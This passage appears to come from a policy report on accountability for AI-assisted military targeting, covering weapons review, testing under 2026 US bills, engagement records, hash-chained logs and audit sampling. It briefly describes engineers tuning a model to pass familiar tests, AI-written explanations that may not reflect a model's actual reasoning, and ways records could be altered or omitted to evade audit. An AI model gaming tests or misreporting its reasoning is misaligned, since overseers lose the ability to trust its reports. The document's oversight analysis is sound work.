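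The database manager's failure did more to cause the deaths but is harder to attribute to a person. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom Small Wars Journal quotes on the school strike, wrote that "people failed to update a database" and that others built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal. The plural "people" is important because many people may handle a database over several years, and none of them neglected a duty if rechecking that entry was never assigned to anyone. British policy helps most here because it calls for a named person for each contributing factor and counts "all relevant data" as part of the software. It also recommends, but does not require, identifying alternative sources when AI advises an operator.

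The vendor can defend itself by showing that the Department approved a specification without a date field. If its engineers knew that the omission misled users but did not say so, the *Boyle* defence should fail, but the bar on lawsuits over combat would probably still protect the vendor. The Department could refuse to buy from it again.

The colonel's legal position depends more on what he knew about the software than on what he knew about the building. If he reasonably believed that every file was current, approving the target in eight seconds was careless at worst. If he had learned that the screen hid the age of old files, and kept approving targets near homes at the same speed, he was knowingly risking other people's lives. That begins to look like recklessness, and it is the most likely basis for a serious charge in the case. Training on the software's weaknesses would therefore increase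 his legal risk as well as his competence, and a commander who wanted to protect his officers might be tempted to leave it out.

Schiff's bill might not apply. It exempts systems that are not weapon systems and those whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. The vendor's model probably doesn't qualify for the second exemption because it also ranks targets, and the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that prioritise selected targets. A court or a Pentagon lawyer could still treat the model as separate software and the bombs as ordinary guided munitions. If the bill does apply, the admiral is accountable for the strike even if he didn't know about it.

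Yet the admiral may also have approved a pace of attack that left the analyst four minutes. The definition in Schiff's bill is clumsy for judging a single strike, but it would tie that decision to a named person. None of the other schemes in the table is designed to do this, although a determined investigator could reach the decision through British policy or a charge of dereliction. War torts would make the state liable for the results, regardless of who made the decision.

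## Review before fielding and after changes

Someone who examined the software before the war could have had the missing date added to the colonel's screen. By the time a prosecutor asks him why he spent eight seconds on the clinic, it is too late to add it. Militaries have three kinds of review that might catch such a problem in time. Lawyers check whether a new weapon is legal, senior officials decide whether an autonomous weapon should go ahead, and testers find out whether it works. A weapon can pass one of these and fail another, so an assurance that a system "has been through review" means little unless we know which review it was.

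### Lawyers, senior officials and testers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, obliges each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when the state begins to study or develop the weapon, and it also covers weapons bought from others. The United States never ratified the protocol but has carried out its own legal reviews since 1974. Lawyers in the armed service that wants the weapon usually write these reviews. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a particular military target.

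A legal opinion that a weapon is unlawful normally ends the programme or forces a redesign. Such opinions should be rare, because the lawyers judge a weapon by its normal intended use, and almost every weapon has a lawful one. A rifle passes review even though a soldier can murder someone with it. The treaty doesn't require a state to publish its conclusions, and states seldom do.

A rifle's accuracy is easy to establish, but a recognition model's ability to tell a missile launcher from a petrol tanker depends on the terrain, the weather and the other traffic. Lawyers reviewing an AI weapon therefore need test results from the kind of place where it will be used. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets, since such software may not count as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare".

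Directive 3000.09 requires the senior review, and *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), lists who takes part. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They apply the directive's requirements on human judgment, limits of time and area, safety, testing and law, and a refusal stops the weapon. Most weapons never reach these officials, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and many supervised defences against incoming attacks.

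When the Department revised the directive in 2023, it added a full-page decision flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that these additions made the process easier to follow. An engineer who can't tell whether a weapon needs approval may avoid autonomy or ignore the rule, so a clear procedure helps people who want more of these weapons as well as those who want them under control.

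Testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises them on what changes when a design removes the human operator or greatly reduces the operator's role. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. Each armed service has an agency that runs these tests. The department's operational test office must approve the plans for major programmes, and it reports its findings to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

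By law, a major weapons programme cannot enter full production until it has completed its initial operational tests, but it does not have to do well in them. If the test office reports that a weapon is ineffective, the officials who buy it can still go ahead, and the office's main power is to make that decision awkward. In 1985 the office oversaw tests of the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. The gun performed so badly that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it. The testers could not have cancelled it themselves, but without their evidence Weinberger would have had to rely mainly on what the Army told him.

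Decision-support software such as Maven fits poorly into these reviews, since it may be neither a weapon nor a major programme. In the authorization act for 2026, as Basumallik and colleagues explain, Congress separately required a Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to complete assessments of the major AI systems in use by January 2028. The second deadline falls almost two years after the war with Iran began. The act counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, and a targeting tool in a single headquarters might have far fewer.

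### What outsiders know about the senior review

The Department has not published how many autonomous weapons have passed the senior review, failed it or received a waiver. When Congress began to require yearly reports on the subject, officials had been "tight-lipped publicly" about specific systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). Those reports go to the defence committees, which do not have to release them.

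Even a published total of reviews would be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that the prospect of facing three senior officials deters careless projects, or that programme managers design weapons to fit the exemptions, for instance by giving each one an operator who can stop it in theory. It would be more useful to know how many weapons the officials sent back, what they asked the designers to change, and how often a programme sought advice and learned that it needed no review. The Department could publish this without revealing how any weapon works.

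Waivers should be easier to track. When the Deputy Secretary waives the senior review, the 2026 act requires the Department to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days. The notice can have a classified annex but must itself be unclassified, so a member of Congress could discuss the waiver in public.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that this rule requires the notice to give the waiver's expected duration but does not require the Department to tell Congress if it extends the waiver. A six-month waiver could last for years without the committees knowing, because the yearly reports might list only new waivers. They suggest requiring a further notice at each extension and regular updates on any waiver without an end date, which would add a few pages a year to the Department's reporting.

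### How the 2026 bills would change review

Coons and Reed's bill, Kelly's bill and Schiff's HALO Act take different approaches to review.

| | Coons and Reed | Kelly | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | The research under secretary, who consults the Vice Chairman before fielding | The director of the operational test office | Three senior officials jointly, before development and before fielding |
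| How long it lasts | Three years | No expiry date | No expiry date |
| After changes | A "substantially similar variant" counts as verified | New tests after a significant software update or a change of environment | New review if algorithms, missions, environments, targets or enemy countermeasures differ materially |
| Waivers of review | Updated legal review only, in a conflict or for a "compelling national interest" | None | None |

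The research under secretary is an odd choice to certify weapons, because that office's main job is to get new technology to the armed forces. The present under secretary, Emil Michael, is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Hegseth put Michael in charge of launching a project on the future of warfare, with Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, as one of its directors. This is not improper, but Michael would be judging weapons from an industry he is supposed to encourage. Under Coons and Reed's bill, the Vice Chairman could advise against a weapon but not block it. The present directive and the HALO Act both require three signatures, so any one of the three officials can hold a weapon back.

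The test director, Kelly's choice, is better protected from this pressure because the director neither develops nor buys weapons. The bill also requires a separate team to attack the system by jamming its signals, feeding it false ones, cutting its communications and trying to manipulate it. Ordinary tests can miss such weaknesses because nobody is trying to fool the weapon. The test office would also have to publish its standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together, so outsiders could judge how demanding the tests are.

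Kelly's scheme has two problems. It leaves out the policy under secretary, although whether an army should want a weapon that attacks people without human approval is a policy question. A tester can establish that a stop control works within two seconds, but can't settle that question. The bill also requires the certificate only for weapons that can choose and attack targets "without human supervision", so a manufacturer could avoid the strictest review in any of the bills by arguing that one operator watching twenty drones is supervision.

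The expiry date is the most useful idea in Coons and Reed's version because it is the only trigger for a new review that doesn't depend on somebody admitting that a change was important. Their bill would also require older weapons to go through the new process, including those the Department had exempted under earlier reviews, unless one of the bill's own exceptions applied.

Coons and Reed's waiver is much harder to defend. It would let the research under secretary "temporarily" waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year". This is probably a drafting mistake for "no longer than", but as written the clause sets no upper limit. The legal review is also a strange thing to waive. Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Deputy Secretary could waive the rest of the senior review in an emergency, but not the legal review. Coons and Reed would let an official waive only the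 updated legal review. In a war, weapons are most likely to be used in conditions their designers did not plan for, so an updated legal review would be most useful then.

The 2026 act's notice rule might not apply to Coons and Reed's waiver, because the rule covers waivers of Directive 3000.09 and theirs would set aside a requirement in the new statute. Congress could fix that with one sentence. It should also settle what happens to the Deputy Secretary's existing waiver power, which the Senate committee's bill does not mention, as Basumallik and colleagues note.

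The HALO Act has no waiver for its reviews, but it is unclear about what happens to weapons that fail them. It would ban any system that the Secretary cannot certify, yet it would also require the Secretary to send Congress a plan for each such system, with any justification for its "continued use". Another section would require twice-yearly reports on systems that remain in the field without meeting the act's requirements. A Secretary who wanted to keep a faulty weapon could cite these provisions despite the ban.

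### A desert model in a city

Suppose an army has a loitering munition that finds and attacks mobile missile launchers. Officials approve it in January 2027 for use in open desert. Engineers retrain its target-recognition model every month on new battlefield images, and in October a commander moves the weapon to a city.

Moving the weapon from the desert to the city could make it far more dangerous, even if the model stayed the same. Suppose the desert search area holds 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers, and the model recognises 95 percent of launchers but mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for launchers. On average it will pick out 47.5 launchers and 9.5 other vehicles, so 83 percent of the vehicles it picks out are launchers. If the city holds 10,000 vehicles, again with 50 launchers, the model will still pick out 47.5 launchers on average, but also 99.5 other vehicles, and the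 share that are launchers falls to 32 percent. The real figures would probably be worse, because a model trained on desert images will also make more mistakes among garages, shadows and delivery vans.

**Legal review.** The lawyers based their opinion on results from the desert. US service rules also require legal review of weapons that a service modifies, but moving a weapon to a different place does not count as modifying it. A careful lawyer would want to write a new opinion, because a weapon that is usually wrong in that city may be indiscriminate there. If nobody asks for one, the legal judgment is left to the commander, who must still obey the law of war and may never have seen the model's error rates.

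The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 handles the move fairly well. An earlier approval does not cover a variant whose algorithms, missions, environments or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved. A city is a substantially different environment, so the weapon should go back to the three officials. It is less clear whether a month's retraining changes the algorithm substantially. The directive also requires new tests when a system's operating state changes, and the Congressional Research Service's primer gives machine learning as an example of a possible cause.

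Under Coons and Reed's bill, the verification lasts until January 2030, by which time engineers will have produced about 36 versions of the model. Each version counts as verified if it is a "substantially similar variant", but the bill doesn't define that phrase or name anyone to apply it. On a careful reading, each version has to resemble one that officials examined, not just last month's version, so small changes should add up until somebody has to ask for a new review. The move to the city might not count as a change, because the clause compares systems with each other and doesn't mention where an army uses them.

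The testing rules in the same bill partly make up for this. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests, and the test director can order tests of any change that might weaken a safety feature. However, the trigger for retesting the whole system is a change to its "state transition matrix", a table of the modes a machine can be in, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and the conditions for moving between them. Retraining can change what the model identifies as a launcher without changing the table. The rule suits conventional software, but it could fail to trigger a full retest after the most important change in this weapon.

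**Kelly.** A change of environment requires new tests, so the weapon should not go to the city without them. The test office would also have to decide which monthly updates are "significant". When a model makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the model mistakes fewer than 1 percent of other vehicles for launchers, they would need about 300 trials without a mistake. If the office counted every update as significant, three years of monthly tests would take 10,800 trials. Computers can run most of these on recorded images, but somebody has to collect new images from the city, or the engineers will gradually tune the model to pass a familiar test.

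The HALO Act would require a new review after the move to the city, as does the directive, whose wording Schiff largely borrowed. The act would add a requirement to test weapons amid realistic civilian activity, which the desert tests lacked. Under the act, testing "may" also examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and reject a recommendation. Congress should change "may" to "shall", because no other test would have revealed the analyst's four minutes or the colonel's eight seconds.

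These results apply only if the model is part of an autonomous weapon. If the same model only ranks targets for an officer who approves each strike, Kelly's certificate is not required, and the directive's senior review probably doesn't apply either. The HALO Act exempts semi-autonomous weapons from advance review. Coons and Reed's bill is the weakest of the three on changes, but it is the only one whose review plainly covers not just weapons but also an "artificial intelligence capability", the kind of software involved in the clinic strike.

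### Who would do the testing

Both Kelly's certificate and the Senate committee's weaker version depend on the operational test office, whose capacity has been shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can refuse the cut, but the request suggests that the Department's leaders think they need less testing.

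At the same time, the committee's bill would give the office more to do. Coons and Reed's version makes the test director responsible for every covered AI system, including those too small for the office to oversee now. If the number of systems doubled while the budget fell to a third, the office would have one-sixth as much money per system. The services' own test agencies could do much of the work, as they already do for major weapons. But they belong to the organisations that want the weapons, which is why Congress created a separate test office in 1983.

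Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in June how the Department would reduce the risks of any new directive that shortened testing, and wrote that a rushed update would endanger American troops and allies. This argument may persuade officials who are unmoved by harm to foreign civilians. It also has historical support, since Patriot batteries killed British and American aircrew in 2003.

A new military command could also take over part of the testing. Section 917 of the U.S. Senate's authorization bill provides for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary of the bill, its commander would be the main operational test authority for such systems and could buy test equipment and prototypes in contracts of up to $20 million. A committee staff member described a more modest role to Breaking Defense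 (2026), with "some test and evaluation authorities". The AFA's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision*, which opposes the command, quotes the bill as giving the commander authority over "all functions relating to robotic and autonomous systems", which sounds broad enough to include testing.

These accounts support the claim that the command would test its own systems, but they do not establish that it would replace the operational test office. Each armed service already has its own main test authority, and the office oversees all of them. If the commander became another such authority, the office would keep its power to approve test plans for major programmes, and the committee's section 1647 would still make the test director responsible for autonomous weapons in general. The greater danger is with small drones, which an understaffed test office would probably leave to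 the command because they are rarely major programmes.

The command would also differ from a service test agency in having duties besides testing. Hegseth promised that the very similar Autonomous Warfare Command would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". The same four-star officer would then help to buy a drone, judge whether it was ready and send it into battle. This could help, because an officer who answers for a failure in combat has a strong reason to want honest tests. But the commander will also answer for how fast the drones arrive, and superiors can notice a late drone more easily than a skipped test.

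Congress's agreement may not matter much. The Senate bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The internal memo that Vincent obtained sets a deadline of 31 December for consulting Congress on the command's powers and calls for the command to be working by October 2027. According to the memo, the Secretary can delegate "available authorities as necessary" if no law is passed. The Secretary could not hand over duties that a statute gives to the test director, but could give the command many of the tests that no statute covers.

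### What delay costs

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, states that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument for speed has merit. Suppose a full review takes three months and an army reviews one version of a model at a time. It can then field only four of the twelve versions its engineers produce in a year. An enemy that repaints its launchers in January may be safe from the weapon until April or later. In the meantime, the army will use something else, perhaps an older missile that kills more bystanders or a crew that has to fly closer to the target.

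There is little evidence that review causes such delays, though. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) gives the clearest recent example, a memo meant to reform the Department's "historically lengthy approval processes" for weapons that shoot down drones. Slow approval of these weapons can lead to deaths. But the directive already exempts most of them from senior review if an operator supervises them, so the autonomy review can't be the main reason they were late. Buying rules, budgets and safety approvals are more likely causes.

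In 2011 the Pentagon's operational test office and acquisition officials examined dozens of major programmes that had fallen behind schedule, and they also found that testing was seldom the cause. More often, tests had revealed that a weapon did not work. The test office had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the programmes were mostly aircraft, ships and vehicles that took years to build. Testing is harder to fit in for a drone whose software changes every month, because even a short test can take up much of the time before the next version.

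The U.S. Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution to the same problem in medical devices. A company that sells diagnostic software can ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The plan describes which changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what test results would rule it out. The company can then update the software within those limits without a new application, but it must submit any other change for review.

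The same approach would suit the desert weapon. Officials could approve monthly retraining in advance, on condition that each version passes an automatic test on images the engineers have never seen, with a fixed limit on how many ordinary vehicles it may mistake for launchers. The test would take hours. The approval would also name the desert as the place of use, so moving the weapon to the city would require a new review, however well the latest version had scored. Because the strictness of the test depends on who sets the limit, the Pentagon would need a reviewer who does not work for the organisation that wants the product, as the Food and Drug Administration already has.

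## Records and audit

A review before fielding can establish that a colonel's screen shows the date of every file, but not whether he still reads the dates in the third week of a war. Unless someone watches him constantly, only a record can show that.

An audit is an independent check of people's conduct against a standard, based on records. Testing examines what a system can do. In monitoring, the people who run a system watch it operate and can fix a fault within minutes, but they are judging their own work. An investigation starts from a strike that somebody already suspects. Auditors also examine strikes that nobody has complained about, because most careless approvals do no visible harm. If the software is right 95 times in 100, an officer who approves everything unread will be right just as often, and nobody will investigate the correct approvals.

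*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, distinguishes an audit from the software that supports it. Software can collect logs, run checks and print a report, but the report is only evidence. The audit also needs a defined scope, authority, independence and a process for correcting the problems it finds.

An audit also needs a standard, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a poor one for this purpose. The paperwork behind a targeting program may not supply a better one. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) followed a hypothetical targeting program through the Pentagon's procedure for buying software. The core guidance did not call for a dedicated document on human oversight, and managers had no fixed way to verify that oversight was technically possible before the program moved into execution. An auditor who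 wanted to compare a headquarters' practice with the program's commitments might therefore find none on file. A commander could fill the gap with an order specific enough for an auditor to check whether officers obeyed it, such as "open the latest image of any target in a built-up area, and check its date".

### What to record

For the strike on the clinic, a useful record would contain at least the following.

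| Item | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Data on the screen | Whether the colonel could have seen that the file was three years old |
| Model version and settings | Which model ranked the clinic, and whether anyone had reviewed that version |
| Recommendation and confidence | How strongly the software favoured the clinic over other buildings |
| Files and images opened | Whether the colonel looked at anything besides the ranking |
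| Time spent | The eight seconds |
| Decision | Whether the colonel approved this target, and how often he refuses one |
| Reasons | What he thought made the building a military target |
| Accountable person | Who approved the strike, and who set the pace of work |

The record has to include refusals, or an auditor cannot tell an officer who checks carefully from one who approves everything. The time an officer spends on a decision is easy to misread, as the dispute over the Lavender reports showed, so the record should also link each decision to the analyst's earlier work on the target.

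Civilian rules already call for much of this record-keeping. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes software that checks companies' logs against the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to purely military AI. The software checks for the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator, any risk flags, and a link to the model version that would let someone reproduce the result. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes stricter requirements for actions that are severe or hard to reverse. A named person must approve them, and the justification must be recorded. The log also shows when the system denied someone access.

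The three U.S. Senate bills with records clauses are less specific. Kelly's bill calls for records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" sufficient to review compliance after an engagement. It doesn't mention the model version, the time spent or the officer's reasons. A strict reading of "sufficient" could require most of these, since nobody can review the colonel's conduct without knowing what he saw. But the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a program manager with an old database could argue that keeping some of these records isn't practicable.

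Schiff's HALO Act, also a U.S. Senate bill, uses almost the same list without that qualifier and adds the name of the designated commander. Its review before fielding would check for "secure logging", but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. The Secretary would also have to report every year on gaps in the equipment needed for traceability, audits and forensics. This is sensible, because a duty to keep records achieves little if a headquarters' software can't produce them.

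Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, has the best coverage. It expressly includes AI that fuses intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations, so the clinic program could not be exempted as mere software. Before such a program went into operation, a senior official would have to ensure that its logging, auditability and record retention were good enough for oversight and investigation.

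None of the three bills sets a retention period or requires anyone to audit the records. The European act requires records to be kept for at least six months, according to *ComplianceAtlas*. That would be too short for a war, because a unit could lawfully delete the evidence before an outsider was allowed to ask for it.

A more ambitious design would tie each record to the rules in force at the time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that armed forces register the exact state of each model, attach the weapons review to that registered state, and link each decision record to the orders the system was operating under. An auditor could then see that a model approved for the desert had been choosing targets in a city. The paper also proposes that the software apply the commander's orders to each engagement "at the speed of the system". It is doubtful that this counts as human judgment,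 but the registry would be worth having without it.

### Sealing the record against later changes

When a strike goes wrong, the people who hold the record may have the strongest reason to change it. Outsiders could guard against this by keeping copies, but no military will give them footage of its targets. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way around this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that favours a ban on autonomous weapons. They wanted to let inspectors verify such a ban.

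The method depends on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. A common version, SHA-256, produces 256-bit codes. To alter a record without changing its code, someone would have to try about 2^256 variations, a number with 78 digits.

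The proposal works as follows for a remotely operated weapon:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and a video that includes the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying the operator and the commander, which might be stored in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The data from just before the operator selects the target until the command to attack becomes the primary record. The state keeps it.
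3. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command.
4. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also notes when the weapon fired and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from an international body periodically collect the hashes and check that the boxes work.
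6. If a strike later looks suspicious, the inspectors ask the state for the original record and hash it again. If the new code matches the one they hold, nobody has changed the record.

A match proves that the record is the one the state sealed at the time. The two time stamps show whether the command came before the shot, as it must have if a person ordered the shot. The code on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with that control station. A state that refuses to produce a record cannot pretend the engagement never happened, because the inspectors already hold the record's code.

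The scheme proves less about who gave the command, which Gubrud and Altmann concede is difficult to prove. A video of hands on a joystick is some evidence, but software can now generate one, and a state could feed a false video into the recorder before sealing it. The state would have to prepare the forgery before the attack, which is much harder than editing a file a month later, but the hash would then protect the forgery as well as it protects a true record. If the colonel did approve the clinic as a target in eight seconds, a perfect seal would prove only that he did so, and the auditor would still have to judge whether that was adequate.

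Gubrud and Altmann somewhat overstate the secrecy of their database. They say a thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but the database would also contain time stamps showing when and how often a force had attacked. Short records can also be guessed. If a file held only the word "approved" or "refused", a thief could hash both words and see which result matched the stored code. Engineers solve this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it.

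*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) fills some of the gaps in earlier work. Munitions that destroy themselves on impact, along with any onboard recorder, would send their data to the control station just before the attack. Inspectors would request records at random or when something looked odd, such as a reaction too fast for a person or more sub-swarms than the available operators could control. States could delay handing over the original records until they no longer mattered to the fighting, probably for months but not much more than a year. Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible and the main obstacle is a lack of political will, but says researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

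The simplest way to cheat is to leave an engagement out. Hashing each record separately doesn't reveal this if inspectors never receive the code. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a paper on software that tests computer systems by attacking them, uses a chain of hashes instead. Each code is calculated from the new record together with the previous code:

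h_i = H(r_i ‖ h_{i−1})

Here r_i is the new record, h_{i−1} is the previous code, and H is the hash function applied to the two joined together. If somebody removes record 40, code 41 no longer matches. But a person who controls the whole log can remove record 40 and recalculate every later code, and the chain will look intact. The paper therefore requires the system to periodically store a code outside the log, for example in a public register or a store that nobody can overwrite. A chain rebuilt after that will not match the stored code.

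The interval between codes matters in war. If a headquarters lodged a code only at midnight each day, it could rewrite everything recorded since the previous midnight without detection. On the first day of the war with Iran, that would have included the records for about 1,000 targets. Lodging a code every minute would add very little data, since each is only 32 bytes long. An American headquarters could do this without a treaty by sending its codes to an inspector general or to Congress's audit office, the GAO, and keeping the footage to itself.

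### How many approvals to check

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days of the campaign against Iran. No one will audit all of them, but auditing a random sample can still reveal a recurring bad practice.

If a share p of approvals was inadequately checked, the chance that any one randomly chosen approval was properly checked is 1 − p. The chance that all n approvals in a sample were properly checked is (1 − p)^n, provided the sample is small compared with the total. The sample therefore contains at least one bad approval with probability

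1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 2 percent and n = 150, this is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 percent. An auditor who spends half an hour on each record would need 75 hours, or roughly two weeks, to check all 150.

This calculation assumes that the records reveal every inadequate check, and often they won't. If the log doesn't show which files the colonel opened, an auditor may see nothing wrong with the clinic approval. If the records expose a share d of the inadequate checks, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. The same 150 records then give only a 78 percent chance of finding a problem if d is one half, and 26 percent if d is one tenth.

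| Share inadequately checked | Sample needed for 95% | Sample needed if records expose half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |

Better records save auditors a lot of work, which is a practical reason to log the files opened and the time spent. If the records can't show a problem, auditors won't find it by checking a larger sample.

If each strike counts as one approval, a 2 percent failure rate across the campaign would mean 260 inadequately checked strikes. A sample of 150 would contain about three of them on average. The commander would learn that something was wrong, but some 257 would remain undiscovered. If the sample contained no failures, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 2 percent, so there could still be nearly 260 inadequately checked strikes.

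Auditors can find failures with fewer records by sampling where failures are likely. Suppose 1,300 of the 13,000 approvals took less than ten seconds, and all 260 bad ones were among them. The failure rate in that group would be 20 percent, and a random sample of 14 records would give a 95 percent chance of finding a bad approval. Auditors should still sample some of the slower approvals, or officers will learn to avoid review by waiting slightly longer before they approve.

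The auditor must also choose the sample, and only after the headquarters has sealed its records. If a unit knew in advance which approvals the auditor would read, it would take care over those. ICRAC's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* likewise suggests a quota of routine random inspections in addition to inquiries into suspicious events. Random checks have some deterrent value even when they are rare. If 150 of 13,000 approvals are audited and the records show any skimping, an officer who skimps on one target has about a 1 percent chance of being caught, and one who skimps on a hundred has about a 69 percent chance.

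### The Navy's submarine safety programme

Submarines provide a good American example of a safety rule that depends on evidence. On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off Cape Cod, killing all 129 men aboard. A naval inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During the ship's last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of these joints with ultrasound and found 14 percent below standard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who gave Congress these figures in 2003, said that at that rate the ship would have had more than 400 substandard joints.

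That sample was about as large as the one in the calculation above, and it worked. But the shipyard was testing joints only to the extent that it didn't delay the ship. Someone knew about the finding, but no one was required to act on it, and the ship went to sea.

In December 1963 the US Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE to prevent another loss like that of the submarine Thresher. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or help the boat recover from flooding. Each part requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. The Navy accepts an X-ray of a weld, for example, but not a foreman's assurance that the weld is fine. It certifies a submarine only when the evidence is complete, and an uncertified submarine may not operate freely down to its full rated depth. If a worker later opens a certified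 system to repair it, the shipyard must produce new evidence. Auditors regularly inspect the ships and the shipyards and offices that maintain them. A manager who is behind schedule cannot waive a technical requirement alone, because engineers and safety staff outside the manager's control have to agree.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of this improvement, because submarine design, navigation and training also improved over the same decades.

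The programme has also shown that objective evidence can be false. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for more than 240 batches of steel intended for Navy submarines, and pleaded guilty in 2021. She had done this for decades before a colleague noticed altered records in 2017. Retesting a few steel samples at random would have had a good chance of exposing the false results, but a hash would not have exposed them because they were false when first recorded.

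A targeting audit could borrow much from SUBSAFE. It could check a few facts, such as whether the model version had passed review, whether the display showed the age of each file, and whether each reviewer had enough time. It could also require a headquarters to stop using a program whose evidence was missing, just as SUBSAFE keeps uncertified submarines out of deep water.

The analogy with SUBSAFE does not extend to the approval of a target. An inspector can measure a weld again a year later and get the same answer, but nobody can measure how carefully an officer considered a target before approving it. SUBSAFE certifies a submarine's hull, not its captain's choice of targets. A submarine can also wait in a shipyard until its paperwork is complete, whereas targeting data changes by the hour and an enemy is trying to corrupt it.

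The incentives differ too. If a weld on a submarine fails, the Navy loses its own sailors and a ship worth billions of dollars. If a headquarters approves a strike on the wrong building, the dead are usually foreigners, and the headquarters may never learn of its mistake. SUBSAFE has kept its authority for six decades partly because submariners want it to. A targeting audit would have few supporters inside the force, so it would depend much more on written powers.

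### What a log leaves out

The most serious objection to engagement records is that they show what an officer clicked on, but not whether the officer thought about it. Once officers know that auditors count opened files, some will open every file without reading it. Requiring written reasons helps a little, until officers start reusing the same sentence for hundreds of targets.

A log can prove that an officer didn't check whether a building was still in military use, if he never opened the only file with that information. It can also show that a display omitted the information, in which case his state of mind hardly matters. But it can't prove that he considered the question, so auditors should use logs to find failures and never to certify good judgment. Exercises with planted errors are a better test of whether officers pay attention.

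A second difficulty is recording "decision logic", which the Kelly and Schiff bills both call for. An auditor can read the rules that a conventional program follows, but a printout of a large neural network's billions of numerical settings would not explain its decisions. If a chatbot writes a paragraph about why it recommended a building, that paragraph may not describe what produced the recommendation.

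An auditor can instead test the model. If the headquarters has kept the model version and the original input, the auditor can rerun the clinic's file with its date changed from three years ago to last week and see whether the ranking changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't using the file's age. Some models give varying answers to the same input, so the auditor may have to repeat the test many times. The test would answer the most important question about this strike, though it wouldn't reveal everything the model did. It requires the Department to keep old versions of the model. When a vendor runs the model on its own servers and replaces it every few months, the contract has to require the vendor to preserve them.

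The volume of data is manageable. Maven's managers claim that it can now handle 5,000 targets a day, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each record, including its screen recording, took up 100 megabytes, a day's records would total half a terabyte, and those for all 13,000 strikes on Iran would fit on a two-terabyte drive. Drone footage is far bulkier, but a headquarters can store it once and put only its hash in each record. Altmann notes that armed forces already routinely record attacks carried out by remote control. The main constraint is the shortage of people with the clearance and skill to read the records, and sampling is meant to reduce their workload.

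### The audits of 2025 and 2026

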